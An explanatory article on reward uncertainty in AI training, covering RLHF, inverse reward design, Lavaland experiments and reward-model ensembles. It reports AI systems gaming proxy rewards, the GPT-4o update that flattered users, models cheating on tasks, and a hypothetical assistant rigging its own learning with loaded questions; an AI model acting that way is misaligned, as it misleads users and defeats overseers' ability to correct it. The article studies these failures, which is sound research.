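# Training objectives that represent uncertainty over which human values are correct

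## What it means for a training objective to be uncertain about values

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A rule called the reward function assigns scores to states, actions or answers, and the system learns to maximise the total score. Ordinary training treats the reward function as correct, so if the designers chose it badly, nothing in the training process corrects for the mistake.

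Some researchers have proposed training objectives that include several value hypotheses, or candidate accounts of what is valuable. Each hypothesis is a reward function with a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences in rival hypotheses add up to 1. People hope that a system that doubts its reward might not exploit the reward's flaws, and that it might accept correction, since the people correcting it may know something about the right reward that it does not. A short piece of algebra challenges both hopes because it at first appears to show that uncertainty about values makes no difference to behaviour.

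### Where rewards come from and how they fail

Developers can write some of the rewards for a large language model as ordinary programs, which run unit tests on its code or check its answers in mathematics. Qualities such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define that way, so developers also learn rewards from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good an answer is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard recipe. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

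$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. Developers fit the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Since the formula uses only differences, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. This makes two reward functions harder to compare, though it causes no problem when there is only one.

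The language model then trains against the fitted $r$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the model's rule for producing answers. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The objective scores each answer with a single number and does not represent how sure anyone is of that number.

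What $r$ measures can differ from what the designers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) distinguishes the true objective from the proxy reward used in training, and calls the difference the proxy gap. Proxy exploitation, also known as reward hacking or overoptimisation, means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective or that damage it. Early in training, proxy reward and performance on the true objective tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and a high score for such answers is weak evidence of quality.

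In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks were informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Most of its tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

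Developers have made progress on some forms of the problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such cheating is recognisable, but in the sycophancy case the model broke no rules. It gave people answers they approved of, and their approval was a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted.

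### Four kinds of uncertainty

A thumbs-up on an assistant's answer leaves several things uncertain. The user may have clicked carelessly and might click differently tomorrow, which is measurement noise. If the click was deliberate, developers may still not know whether the user valued the answer's accuracy or its warmth. Another user may give the same answer a thumbs-down after equal thought, because people disagree. Even if every user approved, it could remain unclear whether an assistant ought to comfort people at the expense of candour. Philosophers call this last kind of uncertainty, about which values are right, normative uncertainty.

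These kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. Collecting more clicks averages out noise. Reducing ignorance takes observations that bear on what is unknown, and repeating an uninformative one does not help. Disagreement may remain however much data is collected. If 60 per cent of users want frankness and 40 per cent want reassurance, a perfect survey would still show that split. Even a complete record of everybody's wishes would not settle normative uncertainty, unless one already held that wishes determine what is right.

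These differences often don't show up in the mathematics. Suppose 60 per cent of comparisons favour a frank answer over a soothing one. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the frank answer a reward about 0.4 higher. The gap is the same whether every rater chooses the frank answer 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent of raters always choose it and the rest never do. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, and Wang and colleagues attribute the proxy gap in RLHF to compressing diverse, context-dependent values into a single number.

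Most technical work represents only noise and ignorance. A clear example comes from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2007 paper on working out someone's reward function from their behaviour. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the paper's illustration an expert's choices fit a high reward at any one of three different states. So the method starts from prior credences $P(R)$ over reward functions and updates them on the observed actions $O$ by Bayes' rule:

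$$P(R \mid O) \;\propto\; e^{\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)} \, P(R)$$

The quantity $Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)$ is the total reward the expert could expect after taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ and acting as well as possible from then on. If the expert takes an action that would be good under $R$, that is therefore evidence for $R$. The constant $\alpha$ represents how reliably the expert picks good actions, which accounts for noise in the expert's choices. The posterior is the resulting set of credences over rewards, and its spread represents ignorance about the expert's reward. The model represents neither disagreement nor moral doubt, because it assumes one expert with one reward.

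A reader can interpret $P(R)$ as the shares of a population or as credences in utilitarianism and other moral theories without changing the algebra. In practice, the interpretations differ in what could count as evidence for one hypothesis over another, and in whether a reward of 10 means the same thing under both hypotheses.

### Why averaging makes the uncertainty disappear

Take an agent with value hypotheses $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and credences $p_1, \dots, p_n$. It maximises expected reward, and it can learn nothing more about which hypothesis is right. Such an agent behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward,

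$$\bar R(s) = \sum_i p_i R_i(s).$$

To see why, fix a policy $\pi$. The policy, together with the way the world responds to it, determines how often the agent can expect to visit each state $s$. Write $w_\pi(s)$ for that expected number of visits, counting later visits for less if the agent discounts the future. Under hypothesis $i$ the policy is worth $\sum_s w_\pi(s) R_i(s)$, visits times reward. The visits do not depend on which hypothesis is true, so the order of the two sums can change:

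$$\sum_i p_i \sum_s w_\pi(s) R_i(s) \;=\; \sum_s w_\pi(s) \sum_i p_i R_i(s) \;=\; \sum_s w_\pi(s)\, \bar R(s)$$

The uncertain agent maximises the left-hand side, and an agent certain of $\bar R$ maximises the right-hand side. The two sides are equal for every policy, so both agents rank policies the same way and choose the same one.

Ramachandran and Amir proved this for worlds with finitely many states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof with explicit conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and their total must be finite, either because the agent discounts the future or because the rewards eventually stop. The proof also assumes that the true reward is independent of the course of events. The argument depends on this last condition because if events varied with the hypothesis, or if the agent could change course in response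 to evidence, the visits $w_\pi(s)$ would differ between hypotheses and the sums would no longer separate in the same way.

The result also covers RLHF, because the drift penalty does not depend on the reward. A developer who trains a language model against the average score of five reward models is training it against a single combined reward model. The average may well be more accurate than any of the five, but it is still a proxy, and optimisation still leads towards answers whose average score is too high.

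*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls the equivalence well known, but it is still easy to run into by accident. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops a method for inferring a distribution over possible rewards, then notes in an appendix that maximising the expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

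### One choice, three ways for uncertainty to matter

Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan and asks what it thinks. The assistant has credence 0.6 that the user wants candour, in which case a blunt critique (option A) is worth +10, and credence 0.4 that the user wants encouragement, in which case the critique is worth −10. A bland summary (option B) is worth 1 either way. The assistant can also ask which the user would prefer and then choose, but the interruption subtracts 0.5 from the value of its choice.

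| | User wants candour (0.6) | User wants encouragement (0.4) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt critique | +10 | −10 | 2 | −10 |
| B: bland summary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, then choose | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

If the agent can't ask, it picks A, the critique, because A's average value is 2 and the alternative's is 1. An agent certain that A was worth 2 would make the same choice. If A were instead worth either +1,000 or −1,495, its average would still be 2, so the agent would still pick it, and its behaviour would not reflect the 40 per cent chance of a disaster.

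The equivalence assumes that the agent averages over its hypotheses and has nothing more to learn. Uncertainty can affect behaviour only where one of those assumptions fails. In practice, this happens when the agent is pessimistic, can still learn, or uses some other rule to combine its hypotheses.

Pessimism means scoring an option below its average when the hypotheses disagree about it. It is one of many alternatives to averaging, and the one engineers use when they distrust a reward. An agent that plans for the worst case compares A's −10 with B's 1 and picks B. A milder version subtracts some fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from the average. The standard deviation is 9.8 for A and zero for B, so subtracting a little over a tenth of it is enough to make the agent pick B. Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer meant,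 relies on pessimism, and so do many of the methods that train a model against an ensemble of reward models. Pessimism only protects against errors that the hypotheses disagree about. If both hypotheses wrongly scored the critique at +10, a pessimistic agent would still deliver it.

The chance to learn can make an agent careful even if it isn't pessimistic, because it can gain by asking. If the assistant asks and gets a truthful answer, it gives the critique in the first case and the summary in the second. The expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, or 5.9 after the 0.5 penalty for asking. Without the answer, an averaging agent can expect only 2, so it should ask as long as the penalty is less than 4.4. A worst-case planner would not ask, even though the answer would remove the need for pessimism, because asking guarantees only 0.5 while the bland summary guarantees 1.

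In the AI Alignment Forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) argued that intuitions about cautious, uncertain agents are really about agents that expect to learn. An agent that expects no future observation to shift its credences acts on the weighted mixture of its hypotheses, however unsure it is. He measured the prospect of learning by how far the agent expects its credences to move. The researcher Rohin Shah agreed in a reply that uncertainty matters only while there is information left to gain.

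Even that is slightly too generous, because information is useful only if it could change the decision. Averaging favours A over B whenever the credence in candour exceeds 0.55. Suppose the user's answer is right only 55 per cent of the time. It would move the assistant's credence from 0.6 up to about 0.65 or down to about 0.551, and the assistant would give the critique either way. The assistant would learn something from the answer, but asking would have no value for this decision. If the answer is right 80 per cent of the time, asking is worth 3.94 after subtracting the penalty for asking, still well above 2.

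In an assistance game, a machine pursues a person's reward, which only the person knows, so the approach depends on the machine being able to learn about that reward. The best-known argument that an uncertain machine would leave its off switch alone comes from these games, and it relies on the fact that a person's decision to press the switch is evidence about the reward. Once the machine has learned the reward, though, it has no reason to ask again, and it loses any deference that came from needing to learn.

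An agent that can influence what it learns may manipulate its own learning. Suppose the assistant can word its question, for the same 0.5 reduction in reward, so that every user replies "be frank", and its designers told it to take replies at face value. It would then value the loaded question followed by the critique at 9.5, compared with 5.9 for asking honestly. But giving the critique without asking would earn more under both hypotheses: 10 instead of 9.5 if the user wants candour, and −10 instead of −10.5 if the user wants encouragement. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows more generally that an agent maximising the value of such a "riggable" learning process can sacrifice all of its candidate rewards with certainty. The problem comes from a careless rule for turning observations into credences. A Bayesian agent with an accurate model of the conversation would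 avoid it, because it would know that a reply it had forced carried no information.

Other rules for combining hypotheses matter most when averaging is in doubt. An average makes sense only if the numbers share a scale, and it is far from clear that ten points under one moral theory equal ten points under another. A vote weighted by credence avoids the comparison, but A then wins by 0.6 to 0.4 however bad it is under the losing hypothesis. If A's value under that hypothesis were −100, its average would be −34, and an averaging agent would choose B while a voting agent would still choose A. Abandoning the average therefore does not necessarily make an agent more cautious. Rules of this kind appear in work on reinforcement learning with credences in moral theories and in proposals for a moral parliament, in which delegates for each theory vote or bargain.

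Some reward models record disagreement between people, such as the fact that 40 per cent of users would have hated the critique. Recording disagreement does not by itself place a model in any of these approaches. If the next step in training averages the model's output, the disagreement has no further effect. A developer who wants it to count must choose either a form of pessimism or a rule for weighing one group against another. Other researchers make deference to people a separate requirement in the objective, so that a system's acceptance of correction does not have to depend on its doubts about values.

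## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a robot can learn only from what an expert happens to do. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that demonstrations constrain the reward only along the paths the expert took. For example, if an expert driver never encounters ice, a recording of the drive is consistent with any reward for driving on ice.

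In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to written reward functions. Robot designers usually write a reward function, try it in a few situations and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. The function also produces scores in situations the designer never considered, but the designer may not have intended those scores. They therefore proposed that the robot treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one and the environment in which the designer tried it.

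### From a written reward to a posterior

IRD describes a path $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and scores it by a weighted sum, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes proxy weights $\tilde w$, having tested them in a training environment $\tilde M$. The observation model assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true reward:

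$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the paths the robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it pursues $\tilde w$. The constant $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, so the robot learns nothing from her choice. When $\beta$ is very large, she almost always chooses the best proxy available.

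This formula depends on the proxy only through the behaviour it produces in training, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there provide the same evidence about the true reward. By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. A robot that made this assumption could not use its training environment to work out which parts of the proxy its designer had checked.

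Bayes' rule turns the observation model into a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the numerator over every proxy the designer might have written. It matters because the numerator alone can fail to distinguish between hypotheses about the true reward. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A training map offers a two-step route over two cells of grass and a four-step route over dirt, and the designer's proxy makes the robot take the dirt route. That route earns 6 whether or not grass is bad, so with $\beta = 1$ the numerator is $e^6$ in both cases.

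The grass route helps distinguish the two hypotheses because the designer could have made the robot take it by writing a different proxy. If grass is harmless, the grass route is worth 8, and the designer would pick the dirt proxy over the grass one 12 per cent of the time. If each grass cell subtracts 2 from the reward, the route is worth 4, and she would pick the dirt proxy 88 per cent of the time. A robot that starts out considering both hypotheses equally likely is therefore 88 per cent confident that grass is bad after seeing the dirt proxy.

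With realistic sets of proxies, nobody can compute $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly, because the sum has a term for every proxy and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each, and adds up their terms. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths through the training environment, which turns IRD into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

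### The lava example

Suppose the designer tested her proxy on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot then encounters lava. No path in training crosses lava, so the lava feature is zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z(w)$. The lava weight therefore does not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot's posterior on it equals its prior. Even if the designer left lava out of her proxy, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero, the robot does not infer that she thinks lava is harmless.

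Suppose the robot draws three sets of weights from its posterior, which add −5, 0 and +5 respectively to the reward for each lava cell. As before, the target is worth 10 and a step costs 1. The robot can take a direct route of four steps, one of them on lava, or a detour of eight steps over dirt.

| | Lava −5 | Lava 0 | Lava +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
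| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, as it would if it took the proxy literally, but one that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

The worst-case robot's caution depends on its prior, because it learned nothing about lava in training. If the three samples had been −1, 0 and +1, the direct route's worst case would have been 5, and the robot would have crossed the lava. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how bad an unfamiliar thing might be.

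### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The researchers compared robots that used IRD and worst-case planning with robots that took the proxy literally, measuring the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava.

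*Inverse Reward Design* tested a robot in four conditions. In the side-effects condition, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the proxy's lava weight was arbitrary because the designer had never tested it. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps they disagreed about lava, which looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed its proxy literally would head for the lava if the proxy relied on the first sensor. Training does not reveal which sensor the designer cared about, so a worst-case planner using IRD scores a lava cell as grass and goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

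The other two conditions removed the terrain labels. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer forgot that lava might exist. In the raw-observation condition, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, she trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and assigned rewards based on its output.

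IRD robots entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally in both conditions with terrain labels, and the results with raw observations were similar. The raw-observation result is more impressive because the robot avoided lava without having any feature that represented it. Every method did worse with classifier features. The classifier has to give every lava cell some label, and on most maps it has a fair chance of labeling at least one as a target. Inference is also harder for IRD in this condition because the classifier distorts the terrain information it receives.

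These results show that IRD can stop a robot from exploiting a flawed proxy when the flaw involves something missing from training or features that were indistinguishable in training. The researchers created these flaws themselves, and no human designer took part. They left studies with people, and the case of designers who make systematic mistakes, for future work.

### What the worst case is measured against

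Adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis can change which action a worst-case planner chooses, even though that hypothesis still ranks the actions the same way. Averaging does not have this problem. Suppose action A is worth 6 under hypothesis G and 1 under hypothesis H, while action B is worth 4 under G and 2 under H. B has the better worst case, 2 against 1. Now add 10 to every reward under H. H still favours B by one point, but A is now worth 6 and 11, B is worth 4 and 12, and A has the better worst case, 6 against 4. An agent that averages the two hypotheses with equal weight prefers A by half a point both before and after the change.

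The zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary, so a worst-case planner needs some common reference point at which all the hypotheses agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

- Giving the robot's starting state a value of zero under every hypothesis makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- Giving zero to the average features of its behaviour in training makes it try to reproduce that behaviour.
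- Comparing each path with the other paths available, under each hypothesis, favours paths that do relatively well under all of them.

The training reference worked best in Lavaland. The researchers attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it knew. They expected the best choice of reference to vary with the situation.

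They also had to decide how often to take the minimum. A planner can find the worst hypothesis for a whole path, or find it afresh at each step:

$$\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_t \min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

The per-step version is more pessimistic, because it can combine the worst parts of different hypotheses into a reward that no single hypothesis contains. It nevertheless kept the robot out of lava much more reliably, probably because the robot works with only a few samples from its posterior. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar, and the samples score them (−5, +5), (+5, −5) and (0, 0). Every sample totals zero over the whole path, so the path looks safe. Taking the minimum at each step gives −10. The whole-path version would need a single sample in which both terrains were bad, and a small set may not contain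 one.

The per-step version is also easier to compute. Taking the minimum in each state produces one fixed reward function, which an ordinary planner can maximise. The whole-path version needs a special planning method, because its score can't be split into a score for each state.

### What the caution costs

A worst-case planner avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. If the red cells in the lava example had been gold, truly worth +5, the direct route would have earned 11, but the robot would still have taken the detour and earned 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this problem with the example of a giant pot of gold.

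A worse failure occurs when none of the robot's hypotheses is close to the truth. The same paper gives the example of a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those three values probably cannot express "avoid lava but not grass", so no posterior over such sums will contain the reward the designer wants.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) tested this failure in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. They gave a simulated designer a true reward that included interactions between features, then had the robot assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features. The robot's posterior became narrow, which would normally indicate that it had learned the reward, but the robot performed badly in new environments. Pessimism would have helped little, because the remaining hypotheses mostly agreed. A prior that excludes the truth can also undermine a machine's deference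 to people.

### Asking the designer

An obvious remedy for the gold problem is to ask the designer about the red cells. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior well, and several later papers developed ways to choose which questions to ask.

Mindermann and colleagues had the robot offer the designer a short list of reward functions and ask which is best. They illustrate the benefit with a flight-booking assistant whose user would pay \$5 to avoid a layover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight in training, a \$7 non-stop one, but she never thinks to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. IRD can learn from her final reward only that the \$7 flight was best. If the assistant instead asks her to choose between a reward that selects a \$6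 overnight flight and one that selects an \$8 daytime flight, she picks the second, which reveals that she prefers to avoid overnight flights.

A designer who picks the best of five rewards gives one of five possible answers, but comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal any of their 120 orderings. The robot chooses the question that it expects to be most informative about the true reward. In simulations with booking and navigation tasks, repeated small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than full IRD after as few as five questions. Larger questions did better at first because they led to the best training behaviour sooner. The test favoured the method because the simulated designer's answers came from the same formula, with the same $\beta$, that the robot used to interpret them.

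The designer judges each reward by the behaviour it produces in the training environment, so if that environment contains no lava, no question can reveal lava's weight. Mindermann and colleagues noted this limitation and suggested choosing the environments as well as the questions.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) takes that approach. The robot treats the designer's current reward as provisional and proposes a new environment, again choosing the one it expects to learn most from. The designer looks at this environment and revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, 14 robotics experts used this method to design rewards for a car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. In held-out traffic, the resulting cars broke fewer rules, such as those against colliding or leaving the road, than cars whose designers had seen random or conventionally difficult scenes. In some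 of the most useful scenes, the car broke no rules, but in several of these it narrowly avoided a crash, and no rule covered near misses.

In this scheme the robot seeks correction because each revision gives it useful information. That gives some support to the hope that a system uncertain about its reward will accept changes to it. But the robot could only propose environments, so the experiment could not show whether it would have resisted a revision if it had been able to. The approach also depends on a simulator that can generate the dangerous case, since the robot cannot propose an icy road, for example, if no simulated road has ice.

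*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moved the questions into deployment. The robot groups the environments it meets into batches, asks about each batch, and carries its posterior over to the next, planning pessimistically throughout. In a simulated grid world, asking about a single environment brought performance close to the best possible after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. When each batch introduced features the robot had never seen, the batch method needed about 40 answers.

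The pessimistic planner earned far less reward than an averaging one until the questions had removed most of the uncertainty. Strong penalties kept the robot near its starting point, a problem Liampas calls blindness to success. A mild penalty, which subtracted the variance of the reward from its average, gave a better balance than a strong one or the per-step minimum. The answers again came from a simulation, and a real designer would have to answer each question separately for every environment in a batch.

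The best evidence from people comes from a simpler method. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that worked in all of them. The robot then combined the rewards into a posterior using the IRD observation model. In studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this took people 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single reward. The robot also lost 69.8 per cent less reward to bad choices in new environments. Participants had seen the behaviour they were to reproduce, so the studies tested whether people could express a goal but not whether they had the right one.

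Ratner and colleagues' robot maximised the average reward, so the gain came from combining several imperfect rewards into a more accurate one. Much of the value of inverse reward design may come from this better use of evidence, which does not require pessimism. However, maximising an average does not protect against lava that was absent from all the training environments.

### Scaling up in 2025 and 2026

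Early Bayesian methods solved a planning problem for each reward they considered, which limited them to small tasks. Recent work avoids this by training a neural network to approximate the posterior. Baur and colleagues train one that takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. It learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together, with a separate formula for how each kind of feedback depends on the reward. The formula for stops assumes that a supervisor becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate, so a stop is evidence that its recent actions were poor. Combining all four kinds of feedback gave better results than any one alone, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

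The method accepts any feedback for which someone can write such a formula, so in principle a designer's written reward could be a fifth kind. But Baur and colleagues did not test one. The lava example relied on an untested weight keeping its prior exactly. Their neural network instead has to extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data, and the training objective does not guarantee that its variance will be large there.

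In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They took pairs of completions, one from an ordinary model and one from a model trained to be less toxic, and inferred a posterior over the reward that would explain the difference. The posterior narrowed as they added data in rounds, and its remaining spread helped flag prompts on which the inferred reward was unreliable. Training the ordinary model on the inferred reward then reduced its toxicity about as much as training it on the original reward. This training used the posterior's mean, so the uncertainty did not affect the model's reward. Developers who want uncertainty to affect training usually penalise disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

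In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) kept worst-case planning but did not use a posterior. They assume only that the true reward has some correlation $r$ with the proxy across the situations a trusted reference policy visits, and they train a policy against the worst reward consistent with that assumption. They fix each candidate reward's mean and spread under the reference policy, which puts the candidates on the same scale and provides the common reference point that worst-case planning needs.

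With the mean set to 0 and the spread to 1, any candidate reward equals $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times some component unrelated to the proxy. The worst candidate is the one whose unrelated component most heavily penalises the new policy's departures from the reference. The training objective is therefore

$$\max_\pi\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}] \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

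The $\chi^2$ term measures how far the policy's pattern of visits $\mu_\pi$ has moved from the reference pattern $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. Subtracting the squared proxy reward removes the part of that movement that follows the proxy, so the penalty applies only to the rest. With a correlation of 0.9, the penalty has about half the weight of the proxy reward, and with 0.4 it has more than twice the weight. In places the reference policy never visits, which correspond to the lava in the inverse reward design example, the correlation doesn't limit the true reward, so the worst case is unboundedly bad.

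The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on RLHF with a small language model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The method is designed to maximise worst-case return, and its policies did better on that measure than those of an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy without searching for the worst reward. On the true reward, its policies were only competitive with the alternatives. There is no principled way to choose $r$ yet, so the researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return.

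Recognising unfamiliar situations was also difficult. A neural network estimated how often the reference policy visits each situation. When the network had too little training, policies entered situations the reference policy never visited, though more training reduced this. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no unvisited situations, but Liu and colleagues could not rule out that it had missed rare ones.

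To keep the method from being too cautious, they also tried restricting the candidate rewards to weighted sums of known features, as in Lavaland. This gave the best worst-case results when the true reward used those features. When the true reward depended on features that were unavailable to the policy in training, the restricted version did worse, while the unrestricted version still did well.

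## Reward-model ensembles: rules for penalising disagreement

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over all the rewards that a large neural network could represent. Developers who doubt a reward model therefore often train several and compare their scores. If the models disagree about an answer, at least one is wrong, and a policy trained on that model might learn to exploit its mistake. Training requires a single reward for each answer, so the developer must choose a rule for combining the scores.

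### Where the members come from

The members of an ensemble usually differ only in the random seed used for training, which determines such things as the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the examples. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to one plain factual answer about who created Superman.

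Running every ensemble member on every answer takes a lot of compute. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long to score answers as a single reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including designs that need less compute. Some attach several small output networks, called heads, to one shared language model. A Bayesian alternative keeps a single reward model and computes an approximate posterior over some of its weights, often those of the last layer. In the comparison, the quality of the estimates depended most on the underlying model's size and earlier training.

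The members of an ensemble need a common zero point, which comparisons alone do not give them. If one member scored every answer ten points lower than the others did, its score would nearly always be the minimum, and the variance would be large even if all the members ranked the answers identically. When *RewardUQ* trains several heads, it penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls every head's scores towards zero.

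### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For members $R_1, \dots, R_k$ they are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance:

$$\hat\mu = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \hat\mu - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

Suppose ten ensemble members score an answer, eight at +1 and two at −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64, so the third rule, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean, gives 0.28 when $\lambda = 0.5$. If all ten members score a duller answer at 0.4, that answer gets 0.4 under every rule. It therefore ranks below the disputed answer under the mean and above it under the other two rules.

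The mean does not protect against a member that greatly overrates an answer, because the error still raises the average. The minimum protects against overrating as long as one member scores the answer correctly, but one member that underrates a good answer is enough to give it a low reward. The variance rule is a compromise between the two, and its strength depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

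### The 2023 experiment

Testing these rules requires knowing when a policy has become worse, but having people judge every answer would cost too much. Following earlier work on overoptimisation, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained much smaller proxy reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against the proxies and used the gold model to score the results. In some runs they flipped 25 per cent of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

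Each ensemble had five members, all trained on the same data with different seeds. The researchers optimised against the ensembles in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n answers to each prompt (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the policy unchanged. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy. They ran it for 3,000 steps on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

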